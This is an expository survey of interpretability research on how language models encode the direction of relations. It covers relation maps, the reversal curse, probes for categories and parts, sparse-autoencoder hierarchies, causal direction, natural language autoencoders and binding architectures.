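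The maps can also recover a fact when the model gives a wrong answer. When a prompt repeated a false statement, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually repeated it too. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was correct 2 per cent of the time, while the relation's map, applied to the activation at the subject, was correct 54 per cent.

### Reversing the map

If $W_r$ has an inverse, one can go from object to subject:

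$$s \approx W_r^{-1}(o - b_r)$$

Inverting $W_r$ requires each object to have only one subject, as with "is the capital of". The relation "plays the trumpet" doesn't meet this condition, because many people play the trumpet. If the map sends two trumpeters with different vectors $s_1$ and $s_2$ to the same vector, then $W_r(s_1 - s_2) = 0$, so $W_r$ has no inverse.

Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse to edit subjects. To make the model continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar", they took the output $o'$ for the guitarist Cat Stevens and added

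$$\Delta s = W_r^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

to the activation at "Miles Davis". The matrix $W_r^{\dagger}$ is a pseudoinverse that keeps only the strongest directions of $W_r$. For the relations they plotted, this worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with the one for Cat Stevens, which is good evidence that the model uses these directions.

The edit changes the representation of Miles Davis so that the model outputs "guitar" as his instrument. It doesn't provide an answer to "Who plays the guitar?" An exact inverse wouldn't be enough either, because the map runs from an intermediate layer to the final one. The inverse therefore takes a final-layer activation as input, but the model computes an intermediate-layer activation when it processes "guitar" in a question.

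### The reversal curse

Models also often learn facts from text in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and named this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) links it to next-token training. A text in which A comes before B trains the model to predict B from A, but does not directly train it to predict A from B.

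If a model stored facts as a bag of concepts, recording only that A and B belong together, it could recall either one from the other. The reversal curse is therefore evidence that stored facts have a direction. This direction comes from the text rather than the relation, since "A is B" can state an identity, which is symmetric, and the model still learns it in only one direction.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that a failure of binding causes the reversal curse. They suspect that transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle different concepts. For example, a model might represent a person one way when it reads their name and another way when it has to produce the name as an answer. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts representations instead of words, and it overcame the curse without reversed training data or access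 to later words. Adding memory layers that keep concepts separate improved the model further. These results support their diagnosis but don't prove it, because the new design could have helped for another reason.

A more common remedy is to hide words anywhere in a text and train the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two versions of this on four benchmarks. Models could answer reversed questions only when training had explicitly made the first entity a prediction target. Even then, distances between representations and linear probe results suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact. They seem to have learned a second map from B to A instead of learning to run the first one backwards.

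### Categories and parts

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested whether the relation between two nouns is readable from their activations alone. They took the nouns from different sentences, so that no text connected them, and looked up their relations in the lexical database WordNet. For each relation $r$, a probe gives a score to an ordered pair of words with activations $e_w$ and $e_v$:

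$$\phi_r(w, v) = e_w^{\top} W_r e_v$$

It then picks the relation with the highest score from six relations and "unrelated".

This kind of probe can represent direction. Any square matrix is the sum of a part $S$ that is equal to its transpose and a part $K$ that is the negative of its transpose. Swapping the words leaves the contribution of $S$ unchanged and reverses the sign of the contribution of $K$, so

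$$\phi_r(w, v) - \phi_r(v, w) = 2\, e_w^{\top} K e_v$$

For synonyms $K$ could be zero. For "is part of" it can't be.

Cao and colleagues kept every form of the test words out of the training data. This matters because, they report, an earlier probe for categories was over 90 per cent accurate when it had already seen one of the two words, but under 60 per cent when both were new. They also included each pair in only one order, so that the probe couldn't learn about a pair from its reverse. They then trained a second probe on random vectors and subtracted its score, which removes the part of the score that a probe can get just by learning how common each relation is.

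These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B after that subtraction:

| First word → second word | Example | Identifying the relation | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind → category | robin → bird | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Category → kind | bird → robin | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Part → whole | leg → body | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Whole → part | body → leg | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Synonyms | coach → bus | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Opposites | day → night | 0.15 | 0.05 |

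The third column is the probe's F1 score minus that of the random probe. The best score from any model was between 0.20 and 0.30 for each of the four asymmetric relations, compared with 0.12 for synonyms and 0.16 for opposites. These scores measure how well the probe recognises a relation, not whether its answer changes correctly when the words are swapped.

In the last column, a pair counts only if the probe predicts the right relation and, when the words are swapped, the right reverse relation. These scores suggest that activations contain some information about the direction of category relations but very little about the direction of part-whole relations.

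The low scores for parts have other possible explanations. If the probe classifies "leg" and "body" as unrelated words, the pair counts as a failure of direction even though the probe never reversed the part and the whole. The probe also had few training examples, with about 350 pairs of word senses for each direction of the part-whole relation, compared with about 3,570 for categories. Each matrix for LLaMA has 16.8 million entries. Cao and colleagues fitted separate matrices for "part → whole" and "whole → part", although one should be the transpose of the other. A single matrix for both would have had twice as many examples.

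"Part of" may also be several relations. Cao and colleagues cite Proietti and Lenci, who looked in LLaMA-2-7b for a single vector that separates wholes from their parts and found one only within particular groups, such as vehicles and mammals.

### Direction between latents

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't record how its latents are related, but researchers can infer the direction of a relation from how often each latent is active when the other is. If the "animal" latent is active whenever the "dog" latent is, but "dog" is active in only a tenth of the cases where "animal" is, then "dog" implies "animal" and not the reverse.

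This works for "is a kind of" because every dog is an animal. For other relations it can give either direction. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(A \mid B)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

so the arrow always points from the rarer latent to the more common one. The next table shows what this does to an invented set of 1,000 texts. Each pair has the kind, the part or the cause first.

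| Pair (A, B) | Texts with A | Texts with B | Texts with both | P(B given A) | P(A given B) | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, animal | 20 | 200 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | kind → category |
| hubcap, car | 10 | 200 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.05 | part → whole |
| wheel, unicycle | 100 | 10 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | whole → part |
| flu, fever | 20 | 100 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.18 | cause → effect |
| smoking, lung cancer | 100 | 20 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.90 | effect → cause |

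A category can't be rarer than one of its kinds, so the arrow between them never reverses. But a whole can be rarer or more common than its part, and a cause can be rarer or more common than its effect, so conditional activation isn't a reliable way to tell part from whole or cause from effect.

Even for categories, the method needs latents that activate as their labels suggest. Because training favours sparsity, the "dog" latent may come to include what the "animal" latent represents, which researchers call absorption. The "animal" latent then stays inactive when a dog appears, and the link between the two latents disappears.

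Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six types of autoencoder on encodings of images. They used 500,000 images to draw arrows between latents based on conditional activation, and another 500,000 to evaluate the arrows. An ordinary top-k autoencoder produced sensible groups, in which the children were usually more specific than their parent and similar to each other. But most of the hierarchies had only two levels, and absorption was common. Absorption also had a softer form, in which both latents were active but the parent was weaker when the child was stronger.

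One hierarchy divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It uses the same kind of arrow to connect chickens to roosters, which are a kind of chicken, and to eggs, which are not. Another hierarchy puts swimming pools and billiard tables under one latent for "pool", probably because the image encoder was trained on captions that use the word for both.

An alternative is to build the hierarchy into the autoencoder, as Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) do in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each top-level latent has a small autoencoder of its own, which runs only when that latent is active:

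$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \text{ active}} \left( z_j d_j + U_j\, \text{SAE}_j(V_j x) \right)$$

The first term is the parent's usual contribution, with strength $z_j$ and direction $d_j$. In the second term, $V_j$ compresses the activation into a few dimensions, the small autoencoder picks one child latent, and $U_j$ maps the result back to the original number of dimensions. The activation for "corgi" then becomes a "dog" vector plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

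On Gemma 2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents, and showed less absorption. Many of the parent-child groups look reasonable, such as a latent for marriage with children for divorce and engagement. But the design allows a child to be active only when its parent is, so this dependence is no longer evidence of anything the model learned. When Grandien and colleagues tested the design on images, its score for whether children were more specific than their parents was close to zero. The difference could be due to the data, since Muchane and colleagues used text, but their evidence for the hierarchy itself was mainly examples.

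The design also has only one kind of link. Muchane and colleagues mention a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area with a child for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area, not a kind of Bay Area. A dictionary would need additional components, such as latents trained on labelled relations, to record which relation each link represents.

### Rankings on a line

One number per item is enough to represent a ranking. Each item $i$ has a position $s_i$ on a line, and $i$ counts as smaller than $j$ when $s_j - s_i$ is positive. This can encode any total order, meaning one that ranks every pair of items. The comparison is asymmetric because swapping the items changes the sign. It is also transitive, so a model that has learned that A is below B and B is below C doesn't have to learn separately that A is below C.

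Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers on 10, 15 or 20 items with a hidden order. They were trained only on comparisons between neighbours, then tested on items further apart. As the transformers learned to compare these more distant items, the vectors for the items moved towards a line. With 15 items, position along the vectors' main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.96 with rank. The models were also more confident about items that were further apart, as people and animals are when they learn an order in the same way.

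Singh offers a proof of why a line should appear. Suppose the model reads positions along a fixed direction and neighbours must differ by at least $\gamma$. Weight decay, a part of training that penalises large weights, favours the shortest vectors that satisfy this. Anything perpendicular to the line makes a vector longer without helping the comparison, so the best solution has none, and the positions are

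$$s_i = \gamma\left(i - \frac{N-1}{2}\right), \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1$$

For three items and $\gamma = 1$, these are −1, 0 and 1.

The trained models differed from this solution in one respect: the items at the two ends were further out than equal spacing predicts. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, but the proof already accounts for that and still gives equal spacing, so the stretching needs another explanation. Singh measured the line at the point in training when accuracy on distant pairs was highest, and both the line and the accuracy deteriorated afterwards.

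The evidence from a pretrained model is weaker. Singh tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B represents digits, size adjectives and months in order along a line. Position along one of the main directions of variation had a correlation with rank of about 0.81 for digits. Months fitted worst, at 0.41, which Singh attributes to their being cyclic, with December next to January. But a poor fit to a line isn't evidence for a circle, and with only 12 months a correlation of 0.41 could easily arise by chance. The directions for the three sets were nearly perpendicular, so the model doesn't seem to have a general direction for "more". Singh didn't intervene on any of these lines, so we don't know whether the model uses them.

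A line can't represent a relation that goes round in a cycle. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so one number for each would have to satisfy

$$s_{\text{rock}} < s_{\text{paper}} < s_{\text{scissors}} < s_{\text{rock}}$$

which is impossible. Two numbers are enough. Put rock, paper and scissors at equal distances around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and compare $x$ with $y$ by computing

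$$x_1 y_2 - x_2 y_1$$

The formula gives 0.87 for rock and paper, paper and scissors, and scissors and rock, so a positive result can mean that the second item wins. Swapping the two items in any pair gives −0.87. The formula is a special case of the score that Cao and colleagues use, with a matrix that has only the $K$ part. Categories don't fit on a line either, because a line would have to put either "dog" or "oak" above the other.

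### Cause and order of mention

For causation, tests have to separate which event is the cause from which one the text mentions first. English usually allows both orders, as in "poor sleep caused the anxiety" and "the anxiety resulted from poor sleep". A model that treats the first event mentioned as the cause would get the first sentence right and the second wrong.

Word order affects how well models identify causes. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) rewrote texts so that the effect came before the cause, and some models performed significantly worse, especially when the text only implied the causal relation. *Predicting Directionality in Causal Relations in Text* (2021) also found that implied relations were harder for models, as were relations that span two sentences.

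*Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024) compares sentences that have the same word order but opposite causal directions. In "he was so big that he fell", his size caused the fall. In "he was so happy that he went", his going caused the happiness. To test whether models distinguish the two types, the researchers added "not". "He was not so big that he fell" doesn't imply that he fell, while "he was not so happy that he went" suggests that he did go. With one prompt, GPT-4 answered correctly for 29 per cent of sentences of the first type and 63 per cent of the second. A model that usually answered "yes" to both types would get similar scores. The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old models, have some representation of causal direction, though it is "far from perfect".

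*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), the main study of activations, gave eight models short texts that contradict common sense, such as one stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe recovered the answer that the text supports at least 96.9 per cent of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time, because they tended to fall back on common sense. Here, prior knowledge seems to hide a representation of direction that is present, whereas earlier examples showed that it can also hide the absence of one.

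But the probe's high score may have little to do with causation. Ding and Zhang paired each question about whether $c$ causes $e$ with one about whether $e$ causes $c$, and they acknowledge that the question's format partly reveals the label. They rely instead on a more careful test with six types of text, including ones in which $a$ directly causes $b$, the two share a cause, or they only occur together. On Qwen-14B, the probe and the model's own answers were both right every time, so this test doesn't reproduce the gap between activations and answers. The test also mostly measures whether the probe can detect a direct cause, rather than whether it can tell which of two things is the cause.

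A forced choice gives better evidence about direction than a yes-or-no question. Qwen-7B was right 98.8 per cent of the time when it had to choose between "$c \to e$" and "$e \to c$", compared with 26.3 per cent when it answered yes or no. Both options contain the same two terms, so a bag of concepts can't explain this result. But the model could have picked the option that matched the order of the terms in the text.

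Ding and Zhang also intervened on Qwen-7B, with mixed results:

- They collected the differences between activations for paired questions and removed the main directions of these differences from a late layer. The model's predictions for the two questions became almost the same, with 96 per cent of the difference between them gone. Removing directions found in the same way from nonsense texts eliminated 32 per cent, and removing random directions had almost no effect.
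- Pushing activations along the direction they had found changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.
- Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching text that agreed with common sense corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers.

The first result shows that the model uses these directions to distinguish the two questions, but in a late layer they may partly represent "yes" and "no". The third result has the same weakness, because a whole activation can contain the other text's answer as well as any information about causes.

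A probe for causal direction should keep working when the wording changes. Ding and Zhang tested this with five wordings, including a passive one and a Chinese one. Probes trained and tested on the same wording scored at least 95 per cent, but probes trained on one wording and tested on another averaged 67 per cent, against about 50 for guessing. Much of what the probes detect therefore seems to depend on the wording.

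This is weak evidence for a general representation of cause and effect. A stronger experiment would mention the two events in both orders for each causal direction, as Dawlah and colleagues did for agents and patients. It would also swap cause and effect in the activations to test whether the model then names the other event as the cause.

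## Which decompositions and architectures preserve order, and what do they cost?

A tool that analyses an existing model can only preserve order that the model's activations already contain. Someone who builds a new network can choose where to encode order, but has to show that the network still works well. Most of the proposals below are tools for existing models, and the last few build binding into the network.

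### A latent for each relation

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, reserve one latent of a sparse autoencoder for each relation on a fixed list, such as "birth city" or "employer". They call these latents slots, and leave 10,000 or more other latents free. They first train the SAE to reconstruct activations, then continue training with labels that name the relation in each question. With $z_c$ for the slots and $z_f$ for the free latents, the loss is

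$$\lambda_1\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda_2\|z\|_1 + \lambda_3\,\text{CE}(z_c, r) + \lambda_4\|\text{corr}(z_c, z_f)\|^2 + \lambda_5\,\text{CE}(V(z_c), a)$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms. The third uses cross-entropy (CE), which is large when the correct option gets a low probability, so it pushes the slot for the labelled relation $r$ to be the most active. The fourth penalises correlations between slots and free latents, so that information about the relation stays in the slots. In the fifth, a small extra network $V$ predicts the answer $a$ from the slots.

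Yang and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. In a middle layer, the correct slot was the most active for every test question, and for 91 per cent of questions with new wording. Adding a different slot's direction to the activation usually changed the answer to match. For example, when they added the "university" direction during a question about where someone works, the model named that person's university. The paper reports a success rate of 84.7 per cent in its main results but 94.8 per cent in its abstract.

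The method did worse on two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The right slot was active at each step, but pushing towards another relation produced the intended answer only 7.86 per cent of the time, compared with at most 2.7 per cent for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues think this is because they changed one position in one layer, while the model draws on many positions to find the second person.

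Naming the relation doesn't identify who fills which role. "Alice is the boss of Bob" and "Bob is the boss of Alice" have the same label, so the third term of the loss rewards using the same slot for both. The slot's strength could still carry information about the fillers, because the fifth term rewards predicting the answer from it. But after training, the fifth term's cross-entropy was about 3.4, equivalent to choosing among 30 equally likely first tokens, so the slot seems to contain little more than the kind of answer required.

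A list that includes relations in both directions would preserve order better. The 20 relations in the two-step task include "boss of" and "reports to". If a question starts from Alice, which of these two slots is used shows whether the answer is someone below or above her. A reader would still have to learn from elsewhere that the question starts from Alice. The swap experiments change the relation but keep the person, so they don't test what happens when two people exchange roles.

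The main drawback is the need for labels. Yang and colleagues also tested 91 relations from a public database of facts. The correct slot was the most active in 98.7 per cent of training cases, but in only 75.7 per cent of cases with new wording or people. Because training forces each relation into its slot, a clean match between slots and relations is not evidence that the model has a separate feature for each relation.

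### Products of activation entries

An ordinary SAE latent measures how far an activation points in one direction. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace this with a product of two measurements:

$$z = (l^\top x)(r^\top x) = x^\top W x, \qquad W = l r^\top$$

The autoencoder then reconstructs $xx^\top$, the grid of all products of two entries of $x$, instead of $x$. Its latents can detect a combination that no single direction isolates. If one entry of $x$ stands for "Alice" and another for "lives in", their product is 1 only when both are present, so a single latent could represent a whole address in the toy circuit that looks up facts.

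At first sight, products also seem to keep order, since $W$ has one entry for "dog, man" and another for "man, dog". But $x^\top W x$ is a single number, so it equals its own transpose:

$$x^\top W x = (x^\top W x)^\top = x^\top W^\top x = x^\top\, \frac{W + W^\top}{2}\, x$$

Only the symmetric part of $W$ affects the result, as Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, mention in a footnote. For the plain sum of dog and man, (1, 1), the matrices

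$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

both give 1. The latent detects that a dog and a man are present, and nothing about which of them did the biting.

The result changes if the activation already encodes roles. With matrix binding, "dog bites man" was (1,0,0,1) and "man bites dog" was (0,1,1,0). The product of the first and last entries is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second, so a single latent can represent "dog as agent and man as patient". A quadratic latent can also distinguish order by the strengths of features. If the model represents "x then y" as (0.7, 0.3) and "y then x" as (0.3, 0.7), the product of the two entries is 0.21 for both, but the difference of their squares is 0.4 for "x then y" and −0.4 for "y then x".

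If the model only adds together the role-specific features of two events, neither latent would help identify which agent goes with which patient, because the activation is the same for both pairings.

Squaring has another drawback. An activation and its negative have the same grid of products, so anything that the model encodes only in the overall sign is lost. This matters for the suggestion by Wattenberg and Viégas to look for relations in the differences between token vectors. Reversing the order of two tokens turns $h_i - h_j$ into its negative, and

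$$(h_i - h_j)(h_i - h_j)^\top = (h_j - h_i)(h_j - h_i)^\top$$

A bilinear autoencoder trained on such differences would capture which tokens are related but lose the direction of the relation, for the same reason the structural probe does.

Dooms and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Latents that could combine several squared measurements reconstructed the activations better than latents with only one, and latents with no restriction did best. Some latents capture subtle distinctions, such as whether "in" comes before a time or a place. These results are evidence that activations have structure that single directions don't capture, but they don't address agents and patients. Dooms and colleagues leave experiments that intervene on the latents to future work.

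The latents also varied with the training settings. When autoencoders differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity, their individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent. But the spaces those latents spanned agreed by more than 90 per cent when the settings were similar. A latent that seems to represent a relation in one autoencoder may therefore be missing from another, even if both capture the same information.

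The method would be very expensive if it had to build every grid in full. Dooms and Gauderis avoid this by expanding the squared error. Let $X$ be the grid written out as a vector, let each row of $B$ be one latent's $W$ written out in the same way, and let $f = BX$ be the latents' values. Then

$$\|B^\top f - X\|^2 = f^\top (BB^\top) f - 2f^\top f + (x^\top x)^2$$

and no term requires the full grid. The computing time still grows with the square of the number of latents, so ten times as many latents take about a hundred times as long.

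### Comparing two positions

A product of two different vectors can depend on their order. If dog is (1, 0), man is (0, 1) and $W$ is the first of the two matrices above, then $\text{dog}^\top W\,\text{man}$ is 1 and $\text{man}^\top W\,\text{dog}$ is 0. The probe that Cao and colleagues used for categories and parts has this form.

Transformers compute such products whenever they use attention. To decide how much position $i$ should attend to position $j$, an attention head multiplies one activation by a query matrix and the other by a key matrix, and takes the inner product. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score is

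$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

The model learns $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, so their product is generally not symmetric. If we write the two activations as sums of features, with strengths $a_p$ at position $i$ and $b_q$ at position $j$, the score becomes

$$\sum_{p,q} a_p\, b_q \; v_p^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, v_q$$

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at the current token and one at the earlier token, contributes to the head's attention score. The term for "man" at the current token and "dog" at the earlier one generally differs from the term with the two swapped.

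Attribution methods trace a model's output back to the features that caused it. A method that treats the attention pattern as given can show that information about the dog reached the token "man", but not why the head attended to "dog" rather than another word. Splitting the attention score into terms, one for each pair of features, could explain this. With 20 active features at each position, there are 400 terms for each head and pair of positions. That is manageable for one sentence, but there are far too many possible pairs to label in advance.

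These terms run from a later token to an earlier one, which is not always from patient to agent. In both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", "lawyer" attends to "doctor". The terms can distinguish the two sentences only if the features at "lawyer" reflect the passive verb or different heads respond to active and passive sentences. The second possibility is realistic, since Denning and colleagues found heads that tracked roles regardless of the grammar.

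Comparing positions also avoids the problem of two events, because the dog-man pair and the cat-mouse pair each have their own score.

### Interactions between latents

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) keeps the ordinary latents, which capture what he calls feature identity, and adds a component for how they combine, which he calls feature integration. For example, surprise with a birthday suggests joy, while surprise with a diagnosis suggests anxiety.

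The integration component has a linear part, which is one more weighted sum of the latents, and a nonlinear part. The nonlinear part gives each latent $i$ a short vector $v_i$ and combines the latents' strengths $f_i$ in pairs:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i f_i v_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (f_i v_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\, (v_i \odot v_j)$$

The squares and the symbol $\odot$ mean entry-by-entry multiplication. Because $v_i \odot v_j = v_j \odot v_i$, the interaction between "dog" and "man" is the same in both orders. As with bilinear autoencoders, the interaction could encode who did what only if the latents were role-specific.

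On OpenLLaMA-3B, training both components together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3 per cent compared with an SAE alone. When Claflin put the reconstructions back into the model, the resulting change in its predictions was also 51.9 per cent smaller. Almost all of this reduction came from the linear part, which reduced the change by 50.9 per cent on its own, while the nonlinear part alone reduced it by 8.6 per cent. As Claflin writes the formula, the linear part and the SAE's decoder are both weighted sums of the same latents, so one could merge the linear part into the decoder. The overall improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model stores relations between features.

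Claflin's intervention tests the nonlinear part more directly. He trained a second SAE on the integration component, chose a latent that responded to combinations of formality and emotion, and set it to different values. The effect on the model's word choices depended on the combination, beyond the sum of separate effects for formality and emotion ($p = 0.027$). This is a modest result for one latent out of 7,500. It also concerns two properties of the same text, which have no order that could be meaningfully swapped.

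The added components make up about a third of the system's 496 million parameters. They are also hard to interpret, because the texts that activated them most strongly mainly contained punctuation and words like "that".

### Explanations in sentences

Ordinary text can express a relation's direction without special mathematics. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic announced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe an activation in such text.

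An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, one copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce

$$\|h - \text{reconstructor}(z)\|^2$$

The verbaliser needs neither labelled examples nor a list of relations. If the activation encodes that the dog bit the man, the verbaliser can write that, even when the text describes several events or one event that caused another.

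But training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, even if the text is false. Suppose the verbaliser always swapped agent and patient, describing a dog biting a man as a man biting a dog. The reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was wrong. Starting from a language model trained on English makes such a code unlikely, but the reward does not rule it out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information, not that it is true.

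The reward for getting the direction right may also be small. Take two activations of length one, $h$ for "dog bites man" and $h'$ for "man bites dog", with a cosine similarity of 0.95. Their squared distance is

$$\|h - h'\|^2 = 2 - 2 \times 0.95 = 0.1$$

A description that is perfect except for reversed roles therefore has an error of 0.1, while a description of an unrelated, perpendicular activation has an error of 2. If the text left out who bit whom, the reconstructor could return the midpoint between $h$ and $h'$, for an error of only 0.025. Adding who bit whom to a text that mentions only a bite, a dog and a man would therefore improve the training objective very little.

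*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) draws a similar distinction between identifying an activation and telling a true account of it from a false one. Across 40 conversations, the correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Matching a description to one of 40 activations succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. The paper predicts that the correct description will not do as well against a fluent alternative that changes one claim, and calls this pattern "identification without discrimination". Swapping agent and patient is such a change, since it keeps the same words and only reorders them.

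Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that longer training with the standard method makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour, but also adds more details that the activation doesn't support. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess. This matters for roles because a description that doesn't specify a relation's direction fits two activations, $h$ and $h'$, and a single guess halfway between them represents neither. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

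Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as detecting that a model had made something up without saying so. Performance on every task improved early in training but later declined on some. They also let the verbaliser use several layers and positions at once, which reduced the number of false claims. Using several positions should help with relations that a model encodes as matching tags on separate tokens.

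The four-sentence families that Dawlah and colleagues used would make a good test of direction. One could ask the verbaliser to describe the activation at the end of each sentence and check whether it names the right agent. To find out whether the model relies on what the text says, one could exchange the two people in the description, run the reconstructor on both versions, and add the difference to the activation:

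$$h \leftarrow h + \text{reconstructor}(z_{\text{swapped}}) - \text{reconstructor}(z)$$

If the model then named the other person as the agent, both the description and the code behind it would have the direction right.

### Networks with binding built in

A tensor-product transformer builds binding into attention. Each head collects information from earlier tokens, then multiplies the result, element by element, by a role vector computed from the current token. This is matrix binding with a diagonal matrix, so the activation stays the same length. An ordinary head applies the same matrix to every sentence, but in a tensor-product transformer the role vector computed at "lawyer" could give "doctor" one role after an active verb and another after a passive one. The network learns its role vectors during training, and they need not correspond to agent and patient.

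Full tensor products store whole trees more exactly, but they get too large. In *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) calculate that a sentence tree five levels deep would need about 30 billion numbers, even with word vectors of only 128 dimensions. They add that sparse approximations are smaller but do much worse on deep structures.

Their own method, orthogonal subspace carving, keeps the memory's size fixed. It represents each filler by $p$ vectors of $d$ numbers instead of a single vector. Each role, or combination of roles, corresponds to a set of directions. To bind a filler to a role, the method removes those directions from each of the filler's vectors, rescales the vectors to length one, and takes their tensor product. The memory is the sum of these products and always has $d^p$ numbers, arranged in a square grid for $p = 2$ and a cube for $p = 3$.

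To find out who the agent is, one binds every known concept to the agent role and checks which result best matches the memory. The correct concept has an expected score of 1. If the fillers are random and the memory holds $N$ pairs, the others add noise of typical size

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{d^p}}$$

which is about 0.16 for 1,000 pairs with $d = 200$ and $p = 2$.

This formula covers interference between different fillers. To preserve order, the method must also keep "dog as agent" apart from "dog as patient". If each role removes $k$ random directions out of $d$, the similarity between the two is about

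$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)^p$$

With $d = 200$ and $p = 2$, removing one direction leaves a similarity of 0.99, so the two biting sentences would be almost indistinguishable. Removing 100 directions reduces it to 0.25. The method therefore keeps order only if each role removes a large share of the space.

Experiments by Pence and colleagues suggest that their method can recover which filler was in which role. They stored 1,000 different fillers, each in its own role, and asked which filler was in a given role. Because all the candidates were in the memory, a method that recorded only which fillers were present would have been right one time in 1,000. With $d = 200$ and $p = 2$, their method was right 99.77 per cent of the time. Among 14 schemes that compress bindings to a fixed length, including Plate's, the best scored 13.18 per cent with vectors of 4,096 numbers and 35.88 per cent with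 8,100.

The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its memory had 40,000 numbers. The older schemes hold slightly more when memories are the same size, but they need a vector as long as the memory for every filler. For 10,000 pairs, one of them needed 3.4 billion numbers in total to reach 97.19 per cent, while the new method reached 99.85 per cent with 2.9 million. Ordinary tensor products needed about 2.5 times as many numbers as the new method for 10,000 pairs.

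Because a role can be any combination of labels, such as "agent" with "event 2", the memory can keep two events apart. But a person or another part of the system has to supply the labels. The method also can't read out a filler directly, because removing directions destroys information, so it has to test candidates one by one. This is slow for a large vocabulary, though the alternative is even slower if its vectors are long enough.

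Most of these tests used random vectors. Pence and colleagues also trained networks to assign labels to items in eight datasets, and their method did about as well as three older binding schemes. A network can therefore learn with the method, but the task has no agents or patients, and the comparison doesn't measure what a language model using the method would gain over a standard transformer.

Pence and colleagues also show that tensor products are a special case of Clifford algebra, in which exchanging two perpendicular vectors changes the sign of their product:

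$$\text{dog}\,\text{man} = -\,\text{man}\,\text{dog}$$

A network that bound the participants to each other in this way would represent the two directions of a relation with opposite vectors. That suits strictly asymmetric relations like "is a proper part of", but not "bites", because a dog and a man can bite each other, and the two vectors would then add up to zero.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares the main proposals. Among the tools from earlier sections, propositional probes and polar probes also preserve order using labels, and Zhang and McCoy's constructed SAEs preserve it for fixed sentence templates. Hierarchical SAEs represent which latent belongs under which, but not who did what.

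| Method | Where order is stored | What people must supply | Tested on | Evidence on reversed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSAE | In the choice between inverse relations, if the list has both | A list of relations and labelled examples | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Swaps change the relation, not who fills the roles |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Only in the activation itself | Nothing | Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion | A proof that products add no direction of their own |
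| Product across two positions | In the matrix and the pair of positions | Labels for a probe, or features for analysing attention | LLaMA-3.1-8B, with Cao and colleagues' probe | Right in both orders for some categories, rarely for parts |
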